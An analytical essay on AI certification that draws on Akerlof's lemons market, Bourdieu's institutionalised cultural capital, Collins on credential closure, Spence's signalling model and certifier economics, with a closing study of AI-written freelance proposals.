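# Credentials and the certification of AI: what institutionalised cultural capital and the record of professional certification suggest for AI systems and developers

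## What credentials, certificates and audits vouch for

A credential is a formal mark, such as a degree, licence or certificate, by which a recognised body vouches for a person, product or organisation (the holder). Employers, buyers, insurers and regulators use credentials because they lack the time or knowledge to check the underlying quality themselves. Anyone who acts on a credential without making that check is called a relying party. Medicine, law and the building trades have long used credentials. Standards bodies, governments and insurers are now building them for AI systems and the companies that make them (AI developers).

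Credentials also bring in money, since a degree can raise a salary and a certificate can win a firm a contract. The sociologist Pierre Bourdieu called an official qualification "institutionalised cultural capital", meaning competence turned into a title that other people recognise and pay for. The title can keep its value even when its holder lacks the competence, so it matters what a credential attests, who issued it and who paid for it.

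### The problem of hidden quality

The standard explanation of why anyone needs credentials comes from a paper about used cars, George Akerlof's *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970). Akerlof supposed that some cars are good and others are bad ("lemons"), and that people can tell which kind they have only after driving it for a while. Buyers of used cars can't tell the difference, so good cars and lemons have to sell at the same price. That price is too low for owners of good cars, who keep them, but very attractive to owners of lemons, who sell, so the cars for sale are worse on average than the cars on the road.

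With many grades of quality, the market can disappear. In Akerlof's numerical example, the quality of the sellers' cars is spread evenly between 0 and 2, and each seller values a car at exactly its quality. Buyers value any car at one and a half times its quality, so every car ought to be sold. Suppose the price is 1. Owners who value their cars at more than 1 don't sell, so the cars on offer range in quality from 0 to 1 and average 1/2. Buyers value the average car at 3/4, which is less than the price. Cutting the price does not help, because the owners of the best remaining cars then withdraw them too. At any price *p*, the average quality on offer is *p*/2, buyers value the average car at 3*p*/4, and nobody buys. If buyers and sellers had the same information, and buyers had enough money, every car would sell, for an average gain of half a unit per car.

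Hidden quality therefore harms the buyers who get cheated and also prevents honest business from taking place. Akerlof chose cars because they are easy to picture, and did not claim that the example was realistic. Used-car markets do exist, and Akerlof's explanation is that institutions grow up to counteract the problem. In the paper's examples, a guarantee moves the risk from the buyer to the seller, and a brand name lets a disappointed customer retaliate by shopping elsewhere next time. Licences for doctors, lawyers and barbers reduce uncertainty about quality, as do school diplomas, doctorates and, to some degree, even the Nobel Prize.

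Unlike a guarantee, a diploma does not entitle an employer to a refund if the graduate turns out to be hopeless. The employer has only the university's word to rely on, so Akerlof adds the condition that the certifying establishment "must be credible". When employers distrust the schools in a poor district, even able pupils from those schools lose job prospects, because their grades no longer set them apart. Certification therefore does not fully remove the buyer's problem, since a buyer who cannot judge the product has to judge the certifier instead.

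### Licence, certification, audit, accreditation

The US Bureau of Labor Statistics, in *Frequently asked questions about data on certifications and licenses*, distinguishes licences from certifications. A licence comes from a government agency and gives its holder legal authority to do a job, such as teaching or cosmetology. A certification comes from a non-governmental body, usually after an examination, and gives no legal authority. Project managers, for example, can earn a certification but don't need one to work legally. Licences and certifications both have to be renewed periodically. A university degree is also a credential, but it never expires, and the Bureau leaves it out of its counts of licences and certifications.

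Licences are far more common than certifications alone. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Certification and licensing status of the employed by occupation, 2025 annual averages* reports that 21.6% of employed Americans have a licence and 2.5% have only a certification. Among healthcare practitioners and technicians, 75.1% hold one or the other, compared with 13.3% in computer and mathematical occupations. The computer and mathematical group is the only one in the table where people with just a certification (6.9%) outnumber people with a licence (6.4%).

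The same distinction between permission and distinction appears in AI policy. *Proof of Claims and Trustworthiness* (2024), from the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration, treats voluntary certification of AI systems as a way to help buyers navigate the market, and describes mandatory certification before release as a form of licensing.

The common vocabulary for products and organisations comes from a standard published jointly by the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and its electrical counterpart, the IEC. *Conformity assessment* (ISO/IEC 17000, 2020) defines conformity assessment as a "demonstration that specified requirements are fulfilled". The term covers testing, inspection and certification, among other activities. A specified requirement is a need or expectation that someone has stated, in detail or in general terms, so a certificate can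 be no stricter than the requirement behind it.

Much then depends on who does the demonstrating:

- The maker may assess its own product and issue a declaration. This is first-party assessment, and it remains so if the maker hires an outside consultant and controls the work.
- A customer may do the assessing, as when a retailer sends inspectors to a supplier's factory. ISO calls this second-party assessment.
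- A third party is independent of the maker and has no interest in the product as a user. Certification, in ISO's sense, is a third party's statement that the requirements have been met. A safety mark that an independent testing company grants to a toaster is an everyday example.

An audit is the examination that comes before such a statement. The auditor collects evidence to determine how far the thing being examined meets requirements fixed in advance. The most familiar example is the yearly audit of a company's accounts. A certifier audits, reviews the findings, and then decides whether to issue a certificate. An audit can also end in a list of failings and no certificate.

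Accreditation is formal recognition that a certifier, laboratory or auditor is competent to do specific work, and does it impartially and consistently. An accredited calibration laboratory, for instance, receives a document listing the calibrations that the recognition covers, and a customer cannot rely on it for any other calibration.

None of these statements is a guarantee in Akerlof's sense, since a buyer who relies on a certificate still carries much of the risk. ISO notes that a statement of conformity does not by itself provide any contractual or legal guarantee. ISO's *Conformity assessment* (2015), the rulebook for certifiers of management systems (ISO/IEC 17021-1), says that every audit is based on samples and so cannot guarantee complete conformity. It also makes the certified organisation responsible for staying in conformity.

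### The certification chain, and who pays whom

Suppose a firm that makes pump parts wants a certificate to ISO 9001, the best-known standard for managing quality. Five parties have a role.

| Party | What it does | In this example | Where its money comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard-setter | Writes the requirements | ISO | Among other sources, sales of the standard |
| Accreditation body | Checks that certifiers are competent | A national accreditation body | Fees, including those from certifiers |
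| Certifier | Audits the firm and issues the certificate | A certification company | The firm it audits |
| Certified party | Works to the standard and shows the certificate to customers | The maker of pump parts | Its customers |
| Relying party | Acts on the certificate without checking the firm | A pump manufacturer | Its own business; it pays the certifier nothing |

ISO writes standards and sells copies of them, and its catalogue lists the vocabulary standard at 155 Swiss francs. Outside companies do the certifying. ISO says that it issues no certificates and lets nobody use its logo in connection with certification. Under ISO's vocabulary, a certifier can also own the scheme, meaning the set of rules and requirements that it certifies against.

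The accreditation body gets its income from the organisations it accredits. The ANSI National Accreditation Board (ANAB), a private American body, supports itself by charging fees for its services, according to its *Frequently Asked Questions*. In the European Union, by contrast, each member state has a single national accreditation body, which acts with public authority, makes no profit and may not compete with its counterparts or with the certifiers.

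ISO notes that accreditation is not compulsory for certifiers, and that a certifier without it is not necessarily disreputable. Customers may be stricter. *Certification Body Accreditation*, published by the British accreditation body UKAS, reports that public and private organisations increasingly write accredited certification into their contracts, though UKAS provides accreditation and so has a reason to stress the demand for it.

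Accreditation bodies evaluate each other against a further standard, ISO/IEC 17011, because no higher body accredits them. Those that pass agree to recognise one another's accreditations. The International Accreditation Forum (IAF) used to run this system for certifiers, and a sister body ran it for laboratories. A single organisation replaced both on 1 January 2026, according to IAF's *Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated Launch Unifies International Accreditation Organisations* (2026). The method of peer evaluation stayed the same.

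The problem lies lower in the chain, where the maker of pump parts chooses and pays its certifier. It hopes to earn the fee back through sales, and in what follows "conversion" means this exchange of a credential for economic value. The pump manufacturer, who most needs the certificate to be accurate, is not the certifier's customer. ISO's rulebook for certifiers of management systems classes income from clients as a potential threat to impartiality, and requires certifiers to identify such threats, reduce them and document any remaining risk.

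### A person, a product, a way of working

Certificates cover three quite different things, and ISO has a separate standard for the certifiers of each.

Certifiers of people work under ISO/IEC 17024. The current edition, ISO's *Conformity assessment* (2026), defines competence as the ability to apply knowledge and skills to achieve intended results, and a qualification as demonstrated education, training or work experience. Someone may have sat through the training and still be unable to do the job, so the standard bases confidence in a certificate on assessing the person's competence and reassessing it at intervals. The 2026 edition also adds requirements for certifiers that use AI in their own work.

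Product certifiers work under ISO/IEC 17065. IAF's *What is certification?* (2021) describes product certification as verifying that a product meets the requirements in a contract, a regulation or a specification. "Product" here includes services and processes. The toaster's safety mark is a product certification. It concerns the toaster, so a buyer can learn from it without knowing how the manufacturer runs its offices.

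The pump-part maker's ISO 9001 certificate covers its management system, the organised set of policies, procedures and records by which the firm directs its work. The certifier examines this system under ISO/IEC 17021-1 and attests that it meets the standard, that the firm has put it into effect, and that the system can consistently achieve the firm's own stated policy and objectives. Natalia Larrimer points out that a company is never "ISO certified", though its management system may be certified to ISO 9001. The certifier has not certified the parts, although a well-run system ought to make good parts more likely.

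The distinction matters for AI because one company may want all three sorts of certificate. CSIRO's *RAI Certification*, the Australian science agency's catalogue entry on responsible AI, lists the possible subjects of a certificate as a system, a component, a development process, a developer, an operator or an organisation. ISO's definitions imply that a certificate for a developer's management system, or for one of the developer's engineers, is no evidence that a particular model passed any test, although none of these documents draws that inference for AI.

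CSIRO also distinguishes between an AI system's trustworthiness, which is its ability to comply with laws, regulations and ethical principles, and trust, which is someone's estimate of that ability. A certificate influences people's trust in the system, which is what attracts customers.

AI already has several kinds of credentials. An organisation can seek certification to ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for managing the development and use of AI. Individual systems can be certified voluntarily, for example under Malta's national scheme, while the EU AI Act requires conformity assessment for systems it classes as high-risk. AI agents, which carry out tasks on a user's behalf, have their own standard, AIUC-1, whose promoters link certification to insurance. Auditors can earn a certificate in auditing AI from ISACA, a professional association for IT auditors. Each of these credentials may help its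 holder win work, customers or insurance cover, whether or not what it certifies is true.

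## Bourdieu's view: a credential is a title with a guaranteed value

In *The Forms of Capital* (1986), Bourdieu argued that a credential and the competence it certifies are separate assets, so a holder who lacks the competence can keep earning money from the credential. He described capital as accumulated labour, which takes time to build up and can then yield profits. Money and property are economic capital, and useful connections are social capital. Knowledge and cultivation are cultural capital, which people can turn into money under certain conditions.

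Bourdieu first used the idea of cultural capital to explain why children's school results differ by social class. The common explanation was talent. Economists who wrote about human capital, meaning skill treated as an investment, counted the costs of schooling and the money value of the time spent studying. Bourdieu thought both explanations missed the most important investment, what parents pass on at home.

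### Three states of cultural capital

Cultural capital in its embodied state is what a person knows and can do. Learners have to put in the time themselves. Bourdieu compared the process to getting a suntan, which nobody can do for someone else. The owner of this capital therefore cannot instantly give it away or sell it, so an employer who wants it has to hire the person. It fades with the owner's memory and is lost when the owner dies. Its value also depends on how many other people have it, so the ability to read is worth more where few people can.

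In its objectified state, cultural capital consists of things such as books, paintings, instruments and machines, which can change hands like any other property. Buying a machine doesn't give a factory owner the skill to use it, so the owner must either learn how or pay somebody who has learned.

Cultural capital in its institutionalised state is the academic qualification. A self-taught engineer may know as much as one with a degree, but any new employer may doubt the self-taught engineer, who then has to prove the same competence again. The graduate can show the degree, which has a constant value by convention and by law. Bourdieu wrote that a qualification has a "relative autonomy" from its bearer, and even from the cultural capital the bearer has at a given moment. The degree keeps its value even though the engineer may forget most of the syllabus within ten years.

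The autonomy is only relative, because schools do teach and examiners do fail people. In *Practical Reason*, Bourdieu accepted that schools pass on technical competence and select the most technically competent people. But he thought this visible work hid another function, which was to confer the right to hold high positions.

The clearest case is the *concours*, the competitive examination France uses to recruit for public posts and to select students for its elite colleges, the Grandes Écoles. If there are 200 places, half a mark might separate the 200th candidate from the 201st, and their order might have been reversed on another day. Yet only the 200th receives a title, which lasts for life. Bourdieu called the cut-off a "magical threshold" and likened the presentation of a diploma to the dubbing of a knight. The magic depends on other people's belief. Employers and colleagues treat the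 two candidates as different in kind, so their careers diverge because of half a mark.

### How money becomes a title, and a title becomes wages

Families begin converting money into a title by using it to free up time. A well-off family can free a parent (the mother, in Bourdieu's example) to spend hours with a small child, and can later do without a teenager's wages. The child therefore starts school with an advantage and can stay longer. Bourdieu described this as a credit that pays off, if at all, only in the very long term.

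The title awarded at the end of schooling makes people comparable in a way that their knowledge did not. An employer may be unable to rank ten applicants by what they know, but can see that all ten have the same diploma, and can replace one with another when somebody leaves. The diploma can then have a going rate in salary, which families depend on when they decide whether three more years of study are worth the money.

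Credential inflation can lower the rate while the student is still studying, because the profits from a title depend on its scarcity. If a town has 100 graduates and 100 well-paid office jobs reserved for graduates, each graduate gets one. If the number of graduates doubles and the number of jobs stays the same, half of the graduates have to look elsewhere, even though they know as much as their predecessors did. Some take clerical jobs that used to go to school-leavers, and others study for a further degree to stand out.

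Bourdieu (1978), in *Classement, déclassement, reclassement*, argued that French education grew because the families with the most money began to rely much more on schools to secure their children's position, and families that had always depended on schools then had to invest still more in them. Titles multiplied and lost value. In his account, people with no title lost the most, because title holders took over positions that had been open to everyone. The classes with the least contact with schools were also the least likely to notice the devaluation. Harris (2025), in *Credentialism at Work*, describes a similar arms race among American workers, who accumulate credentials for their value as signals and get less from each additional one. The organisations that provide the credentials also benefit from the race.

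Bourdieu acknowledged in a footnote that qualifications "never function perfectly as currency", because their value depends partly on who holds them. A graduate with well-placed relatives can get more for the same degree, especially in parts of society with looser rules. The essay's translator adds that qualification, rank and pay are linked unusually strictly in France, particularly in the civil service. Bourdieu's theory grew out of French conditions, so it may overstate how firmly titles fix wages elsewhere.

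### Titles that outlast the job, and the state behind them

A title can also keep its name while the work it refers to changes. Bourdieu and Boltanski (1975), in *Le titre et le poste* ("The title and the job"), asked what sense it makes to treat a primary school teacher in 1880 as identical to one in 1930 or 1974. Studies of social mobility do this whenever they compare a teacher with his son, also a teacher, and record no change.

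Uliam and Fernandes (2011), in *As contribuições de Bourdieu e Weber*, quote Bourdieu and Boltanski's explanation that a diploma resembles money in that its holder can take it to any employer, whereas the standing of a worker who rose inside one firm comes from the post and is worth little outside it. But a diploma that is good everywhere is not tailored to any particular job. The economy changes jobs faster than diplomas change, so a gap opens between what the diploma guarantees and what the job requires. Holders have little reason to point out this gap, since a challenge to one person's diploma threatens everyone else who has it. Employers try to pay as little as possible for the abilities the diploma is supposed to guarantee.

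A diploma that many employers will accept needs a guarantor they all recognise, and in France that guarantor is the state. In the last chapter of *The State Nobility*, Bourdieu traced this arrangement to the *noblesse de robe*, nobles from the legal profession who owed their position to their learning, unlike the old nobility of the sword. They had an interest in the growth of both the state and the schools, which grew together. Boarding colleges that anticipated the Grandes Écoles appeared in the eighteenth century, as the bureaucracy developed. The lawyers and officials invoked merit and public service against the old nobility's claims of birth, and over time they produced what Bourdieu called a state nobility, whose authority rests on academic titles. Bourdieu thought the language of public service was more than a pretence, because people who justify their power by it have to serve the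 public at least a little.

### Collins on keeping outsiders out

The American sociologist Randall Collins took the comparison with money further in *The Credential Society* (1979). He called educational credentials an artificial currency and wrote that the "credential price" of jobs had been rising for decades. By the 1960s nearly all young Americans finished high school and half of them went to college, so a high-school diploma no longer guaranteed a respectable job, and a degree no longer guaranteed an elite one. Some people responded by not going to college, and attendance among men aged 18 and 19 fell from 54% in 1970 to 50% in 1975.

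Collins argued that people acquire most skills at work, so reserving a job for graduates also prevents everyone else from learning how to do it. A factory worker without a degree can't move up into an office job, so he gets no chance to show any talent for the work. Sociologists call this exclusion closure. Collins's example was car repair, which mechanics used to learn well on the job. Large car companies and chain stores had begun to reserve the jobs for graduates of their own training programmes. This gave the companies control over both the workers and the repair methods, and they preferred to replace parts automatically rather than mend them, at the customer's expense.

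Collins wanted to make it illegal for employers to require formal credentials. Schools would continue, but would have to attract students by what they taught. Without credential requirements, workers could move freely between occupations, unpleasant jobs would have to pay more, and incomes would become more equal.

This goes well beyond Bourdieu, who accepted that schools pass on technical competence. It assumes that on-the-job learning can adequately replace formal training in almost every field, which is more plausible for car repair than for surgery, where a beginner's mistakes can harm patients. Credentials shut people out only when they are required, so a voluntary certification does this only if employers or customers insist on it.

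### Disputes over cultural capital

Sociologists have argued for decades about whether cultural capital is a usable concept. Lamont and Lareau (1988), in *Cultural Capital: Allusions, Gaps and Glissandos*, complained of "much confusion" around it. Krarup and Munk (2014), in *Field Theory in Cultural Capital Studies of Educational Attainment*, found that researchers still disagreed about what the term covers, how to measure it, whether cultural capital affects educational attainment and, if it does, whether children from richer or poorer families gain more.

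There is some evidence that cultural capital affects how students do in education. *Cultural Capital*, a set of course notes from the University of North Carolina Wilmington, lists a 1982 study by Paul DiMaggio that linked it to higher grades in high school, and a 1985 study by DiMaggio and John Mohr that linked it to attending and completing college. The notes also cite a critic, the sociologist Paul Kingston, for his 2001 article *The Unfulfilled Promise of Cultural Capital Theory*. According to Krarup and Munk, Kingston and the British sociologist John Goldthorpe suggested abandoning the theory.

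Goldthorpe (2007), in *"Cultural Capital": A Response to the Comments*, distinguishes a "domesticated" Bourdieu from a "wild" one. The domesticated version uses cultural capital to explain why children from some classes do better at school, and is much like what other sociologists of education had proposed. The wild version is a theory of how a whole society reproduces its class structure, which Goldthorpe considers "empirically unsustainable". Researchers who work with the domesticated version often fail to see how far their own findings undermine the wild one. Goldthorpe would leave the term "cultural capital" to those who still hope to rescue the wild version, and use more specific concepts for everything else.

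Defenders have mostly replied that the critics, and many of Bourdieu's followers, define cultural capital too narrowly. Lareau and Weininger (2003), in *Cultural capital in educational research*, argued that it need not mean highbrow taste or exclude technical skill. Prieur and Savage (2011), in *Updating Cultural Capital Theory*, conceded that a liking for classical music no longer carries the value it had in 1960s France. They thought what mattered was how people's tastes set them apart from others, and on that definition they still found strong cultural divisions in Denmark and Britain. But Sullivan (2007), in *Cultural Capital, Cultural Knowledge and Ability*, noted that the concept must still be specific enough for researchers to use. If any advantage that schools reward counts as cultural capital, no finding could count against the theory.

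Most of this dispute concerns what children inherit from their families, and the claim about titles can be true even if Goldthorpe is right. Public records show whether someone has a diploma and roughly what it earns. But finding out how far a title has diverged from the competence behind it requires measuring that competence separately, which Bourdieu's essay does not do. Bourdieu admitted that writing about concepts for their own sake risks being schematic. The relative autonomy of titles is best treated as a hypothesis and tested separately for each credential.

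### The theory applied to AI

Bourdieu and Collins wrote about people and their qualifications, so applying their ideas to AI certificates is an inference. For a certified AI system, the counterpart of embodied capital is how the system behaves in use, such as how often it gives dangerous advice or leaks a customer's data. For a certified developer, it is what the staff do, such as whether engineers still run the safety tests when a release is behind schedule. The certificate is the institutionalised form. Written policies are closer to objectified capital, because any company can buy a good risk-management manual without employing anyone who knows how to follow it.

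An uncertified developer is in much the same position as the self-taught engineer. Each new customer may send its own questions about security and testing, and the developer has to answer them again. A certificate makes many of these questions unnecessary. That makes it worth paying for, but it also means fewer people check whether the practice behind it has lapsed.

If the parallel holds, certification will turn small differences into sharp ones. Suppose a scheme passes any system that refuses at least 95% of a set of harmful requests. A system that refuses 95.1% gets the certificate and one that refuses 94.9% doesn't, although no customer would notice the difference. The first system also gets the same certificate as one that refuses 99.9%. Publishing the scores would help, but many relying parties want a certificate so that they don't have to read scores.

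The value of a certificate to its holder should also depend on scarcity. The first developer to get one can use it to win contracts from rivals. Once the rivals have it too, developers need it just to avoid losing business, and the leading companies look for a rarer certificate. This would not necessarily be bad for the public. If the certificate requires safer conduct, a safety regulator should want every developer to hold it. Credential inflation reduces the holder's advantage over competitors, and it can happen whether or not the holders have improved.

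Rich developers would have an advantage from the start. They can pay consultants who know what auditors look for, give staff months to prepare the documents, and try again if they fail. Bourdieu observed that families with inside information about schools are better at judging which institutions are rising or declining. Large companies are probably better, in the same way, at guessing which new AI certificates customers will come to respect. Collins's argument suggests that if hospitals buy only from certified developers, a small company that can't afford the certificate also misses the hospital experience that would help it build a safer product. The size of this effect depends on what the certificate costs and how many customers insist on it.

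A certificate would also remain valid after the facts it certified had changed. After an audit, a developer may retrain the model, connect it to new tools or sell it for a different purpose under the same product name, just as "primary school teacher" covered different jobs in 1880 and 1974. Other certificate holders might not welcome an investigation, since a scandal at one company would cast doubt on their certificates too.

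In Bourdieu's theory, it also matters who guarantees a credential. Conformity assessment under the EU AI Act has the force of law, which makes it the nearest equivalent to a state-backed diploma. A private standard such as AIUC-1 has to earn recognition from customers and insurers, and the promoters of such standards will probably seek official endorsement eventually.

The parallel is weak in several places, beginning with time. Bourdieu's argument depends on competence taking years to acquire and being impossible to hand over. A model is also expensive to train, but its owner can then copy it freely, and in Bourdieu's own scheme machines belong to objectified capital. Copying makes an examiner's work easier, because a test result for one copy applies to every identical copy running under the same conditions, which is never true of two graduates with the same degree. But a developer can alter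 a model overnight, and a single update can make last week's test results irrelevant. A surgeon's skill usually declines over years, so an occasional reassessment has a fair chance of catching the decline. The gap between title and competence could therefore open much faster for an AI system than for a person.

A company also has no schooling. Much of Bourdieu's theory explains how advantages inherited from a family come to look like personal talent, and nothing in a developer's history closely corresponds to this. An investor can buy an entire developer, including its procedures and its contracts with staff, but nobody can buy another person's education. If the engineers who ran the safety tests resign, the company may still have its manual and certificate but nobody who can do what the manual describes.

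## The economists' view: a credential is information

The American economist Gary Becker did much to develop human capital theory, the account of schooling that Bourdieu thought too narrow. In this theory, schooling raises wages because it makes people more productive. Suppose a course costs a student $60,000 in fees and lost wages, and afterwards the student can do work worth $5,000 more a year. Employers compete for people with the skill, so the student's wage rises by about the same amount and covers the cost of the course after twelve years (ignoring interest). The diploma itself adds nothing to the wage, because an employer who could see the skill directly would pay just as much for it without the diploma.

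Employers usually can't see an applicant's skill, so a diploma may also serve as evidence of it. Michael Spence's *Job Market Signaling* (1973) presents a model in which schooling raises wages even though it teaches nothing.

### Spence's model

An employer starts paying a new hire before finding out what the person can do, which Spence compared to buying a lottery ticket. When choosing whom to hire, the employer has to go by what is visible. Applicants can't change some of this, such as their age, but they can change their education by spending time, money and effort. Spence called the characteristics they can change signals.

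The model has two groups of workers. Those in Group I produce 1 for the employer and those in Group II produce 2. Anyone can acquire any amount of education, *y*, which adds nothing to what they produce. It costs a Group I worker *y* and a Group II worker only *y*/2, perhaps because abler people study faster. The employer can't tell the groups apart but believes that workers with at least *r* education belong to Group II, so it pays them 2 and everyone else 1.

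Nobody gains by stopping short of *r* or going beyond it, so each worker chooses between no education and exactly *r*. A Group I worker stays away if 1 is more than 2 − *r*, which is true when *r* is above 1. A Group II worker studies if 2 − *r*/2 is more than 1, which is true when *r* is below 2. Any requirement between 1 and 2 therefore separates the groups perfectly. With *r* at 1.5, the choices look like this:

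| Worker | Produces | Keeps without education | Keeps with education |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group I | 1 | 1 | 2 − 1.5 = 0.5 |
| Group II | 2 | 1 | 2 − 0.75 = 1.25 |

The employer later finds that the educated workers do produce 2 and the others produce 1. This confirms the employer's belief, so the employer keeps paying educated workers more.

All of this depends on education costing more for the less productive workers. If it cost both groups the same, they would make the same choice and the employer would learn nothing from it. Spence noted that a characteristic can meet this condition for some kinds of job and not for others.

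The sorting can also be wasteful. A requirement of 1.1 separates the groups just as well as one of 1.9, but at 1.9 each Group II worker spends 0.95 on education instead of 0.55. If the groups are the same size, even the able workers would be better off without the system. An employer with no information would pay everyone the average, 1.5, while a Group II worker keeps 1.25 after the cost of education when *r* is 1.5. Able workers gain from the system if they are rare enough. When 80% of workers belong to Group I, for example, the average wage without signals is 1.2, which is less than 1.25. Spence accepted that getting the right people into the right jobs has a value to society that these calculations leave out.

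Education can become a standard requirement that gives employers no information. Suppose the groups are the same size, and the employer believes that anyone with less than 0.4 units of education is in Group I, while anyone with 0.4 or more is equally likely to be in either group. The employer then pays educated workers 1.5 and uneducated workers 1. A Group I worker who studies keeps 1.5 − 0.4 = 1.1, so everyone chooses to study. The employer therefore never meets an uneducated applicant who could disprove the belief.

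Spence made education unproductive in the example to isolate its effect as a signal, but wrote that education need not be strictly unproductive. Becker and Spence can both be partly right about the same academic degree.

### When an AI certificate would inform customers

Spence wrote about job applicants, so extending the condition to AI developers is an inference, and the figures here are only illustrative. Suppose customers will pay a developer $7 million more if they believe it is careful rather than careless, and they take a certificate as proof of care. Getting the certificate costs a careful developer $4 million, because it already runs most of the tests in the standard. It would cost a careless developer $10 million, because it would have to reconstruct missing records, hire consultants and delay a release while it patched together some testing for the auditor. The careful developer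 gains $3 million by applying, while the careless one would lose $3 million and so doesn't apply, which means customers can rely on the certificate.

Now a lenient auditor enters the market and accepts written test plans without asking for the results. The careless developer's cost falls to $5 million, so it applies too and gains $2 million. Both developers have the certificate, so customers can no longer use it to tell them apart. It still costs millions of dollars, which shows that an expensive certificate isn't necessarily informative. A certificate distinguishes the two developers only if its value lies between what it costs the careful developer and what it costs the careless one.

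Customers who noticed the change would pay less. If careful and careless developers are equally common and all of them are certified, customers will pay at most $3.5 million more for a certified developer than for one they know to be careless. That is less than the certificate costs even a careful developer, so some developers will stop applying. The market could settle with all careful developers and 40% of careless ones applying. Five out of seven certified developers would then be careful, the certificate would be worth $5 million, and a careless developer would only break even by getting one. A careful developer's gain would fall from $3 million to $1 million, which gives careful developers a reason to want strict auditors.

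This correction happens only if customers find out. In Spence's model, the employer keeps hiring and sees what each worker produces. A hospital that buys an AI system from a careless developer might go years without a serious failure, and might be unable to trace one to the tests the developer skipped. With feedback that slow, an uninformative certificate could keep its price for a long time.

### A certifier that reveals nothing

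A certifier's own interests affect how much it reveals. Alessandro Lizzeri (1999), in *Information Revelation and Certification Intermediaries*, studied a monopoly certifier whose customers are sellers who know their own quality. In the class of markets Lizzeri considered, the certifier does best by revealing only whether a seller's quality is above some minimal standard, and it can still take a large share of the gains from trade.

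A simple case shows why. Suppose quality is spread evenly from 0 to 1, buyers pay what they expect a product to be worth, and unsold products are worth nothing to sellers. The certifier charges a fee of one half and certifies every product whose seller pays. If all sellers pay, buyers value a certified product at the average, one half, and the fee takes the whole price. Buyers assume that an uncertified product is worth 0, so no seller would do better by refusing. (A fee slightly below one half would give sellers a positive reason to pay.) Sellers with products of quality 0.9 and 0.1 both end up with nothing, and buyers learn nothing about which products are better. If some products were not worth selling, the certifier would need a minimal standard to exclude them.

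If the certifier published each product's exact quality and charged a flat fee, it would earn much less, because sellers of poor products would not pay to have that quality revealed. The most profitable fee would be 1/4, which only the better half of sellers would pay, so the certifier would collect an average of 1/8 per seller instead of 1/2.

Pollrich and Strausz (2023) argue in *On the (Ir)Relevance of Fee Structures in Certification* that vagueness is profitable because fees are flat. A certifier that could charge 0.9 for a result of 0.9 and 0.1 for a result of 0.1 could publish every result and still take the whole surplus. After the financial crisis of 2007–09, American reformers proposed flat upfront fees for credit rating agencies, so that agencies would not earn more by giving better ratings. In Pollrich and Strausz's model, a profit-maximising certifier limited to flat fees earns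 as much as it would without that limit, but issues less informative certificates.

### What buyers think of the uncertified

The certifier in the simple case depends on buyers expecting below-average quality from a seller who declines to be tested. *How to Sell Hard Information* (Haghpanah, Ali and colleagues, 2020) calls this a "prejudicial expectation". If buyers assumed that uncertified products were average, sellers could get a price of one half without paying a certifier. The expectation makes sense if sellers know their own quality, because refusing a test then suggests that quality is low. If sellers know no more than buyers do, refusing reveals nothing about quality, and the certifier in Lizzeri's model earns nothing. AI developers are probably somewhere in between, since they know how much testing they have done but can't be sure how a model will behave in use.

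Certifiers can still make money from sellers who don't know their own quality, as long as buyers can't see who has taken the test. *Selling Evidence Bit by Bit* (Haghpanah, Lin and Siegel, 2026) gives the example of a landowner selling a plot that is worth 1 to builders if the ground is stable, which has a probability of 3/4, and 0 if it isn't. A geotechnical engineer sells an accurate report for 3/4, and the owner can hide an unfavourable one. If builders expect owners to buy the report, they take a missing report as proof of unstable ground and offer nothing. The owner then has no better option than to buy it, and the engineer collects the plot's entire expected value.

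If builders don't expect a report, they offer 3/4 for a plot without one. A good report would raise the plot's price by 1/4, and the chance of getting a good one is three in four, so a report is worth only 3/16 to the owner, which is too little for the owner to buy it. The engineer can therefore earn everything or nothing from the same report at the same fee, depending on whether builders expect one. Only a fee below 3/16 guarantees a sale.

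The engineer can do better by selling the evidence in pieces. Suppose the ground is unstable only if it has sinkholes and is poorly compacted, and each problem independently has a one-in-two chance. The engineer can sell a sinkhole report and a compaction report for just under 1/8 each. Whichever reports builders expect to see, the owner gains by secretly buying another, so the engineer sells both and is sure to earn nearly 1/4.

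By the same reasoning, anyone who sells AI certificates has an interest in persuading customers that a developer without one must be hiding something. Real buyers are often less suspicious than buyers in the models. Dranove and Jin (2010) observe in their research review, *Quality Disclosure and Certification*, that restaurants usually didn't show customers their hygiene reports until regulations required it. If diners had assumed the worst about restaurants that didn't post their reports, the clean ones would have posted theirs long before the regulations.

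### More than one certifier

Lizzeri also found that competition between certifiers can lead to full disclosure. In the simple case, a rival could offer accurate certificates for a fee of 0.1. A seller of quality 0.9 would switch and keep 0.8 instead of nothing. Other sellers would follow, the best ones first, as in Akerlof's used-car market.

But competition also lets sellers shop around for a favourable result, and Dranove and Jin conclude that competition's overall effect is ambiguous. Shopping around is easiest when nobody sees the failed applications. Suppose a careless AI developer has a 30% chance of being wrongly certified by any one auditor, and the auditors' mistakes are independent. If the developer tries three auditors, it has a 66% chance of getting at least one certificate, even if all three are honest. A public register of applications, including failures, would let customers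 see how many auditors had turned the developer down.

### When cover letters became cheap to write

A signal can also lose its value because new technology makes it easy for everyone to produce. Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, studied this on Freelancer.com, a website where employers post small jobs and freelancers apply with a price and a short proposal, in effect a cover letter. Before generative AI, a freelancer had to read the job description and think about it for a minute or two to write a tailored proposal. A language model can now write one for a freelancer who hasn't read the description.

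Galdin and Silbert had the site's records of about 61,000 coding jobs and 2.7 million applications from January 2021 to July 2024. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, and the site added its own AI writing tool the following April. The researchers measured how well each proposal fitted the job by having a language model score it on nine questions, such as whether the writer understood the goal of the task. They removed the points for tailoring if the proposal nearly copied another by the same freelancer. They measured effort by the time between a freelancer's first click on the job and the application.

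Before ChatGPT, the proposals worked much like education in Spence's model. Freelancers who spent longer on an application wrote better-tailored proposals, and if hired, they were more likely to complete the job with a five-star rating. A proposal one standard deviation better improved a freelancer's chances of being hired as much as lowering the bid by about $26, when the average bid was $149.

In applications from late March 2024 onwards, the same improvement was worth only about $15. A better proposal no longer predicted a better-finished job, though effort still did. Proposals written with the site's AI tool averaged 11.9 out of 18, compared with 5.2 before ChatGPT, and the freelancers who spent the least time with the tool tended to get the highest scores. Employers began to rely more on a freelancer's record on the site. The value of a reputation one standard deviation better rose from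 a price cut of $28 to one of $46.

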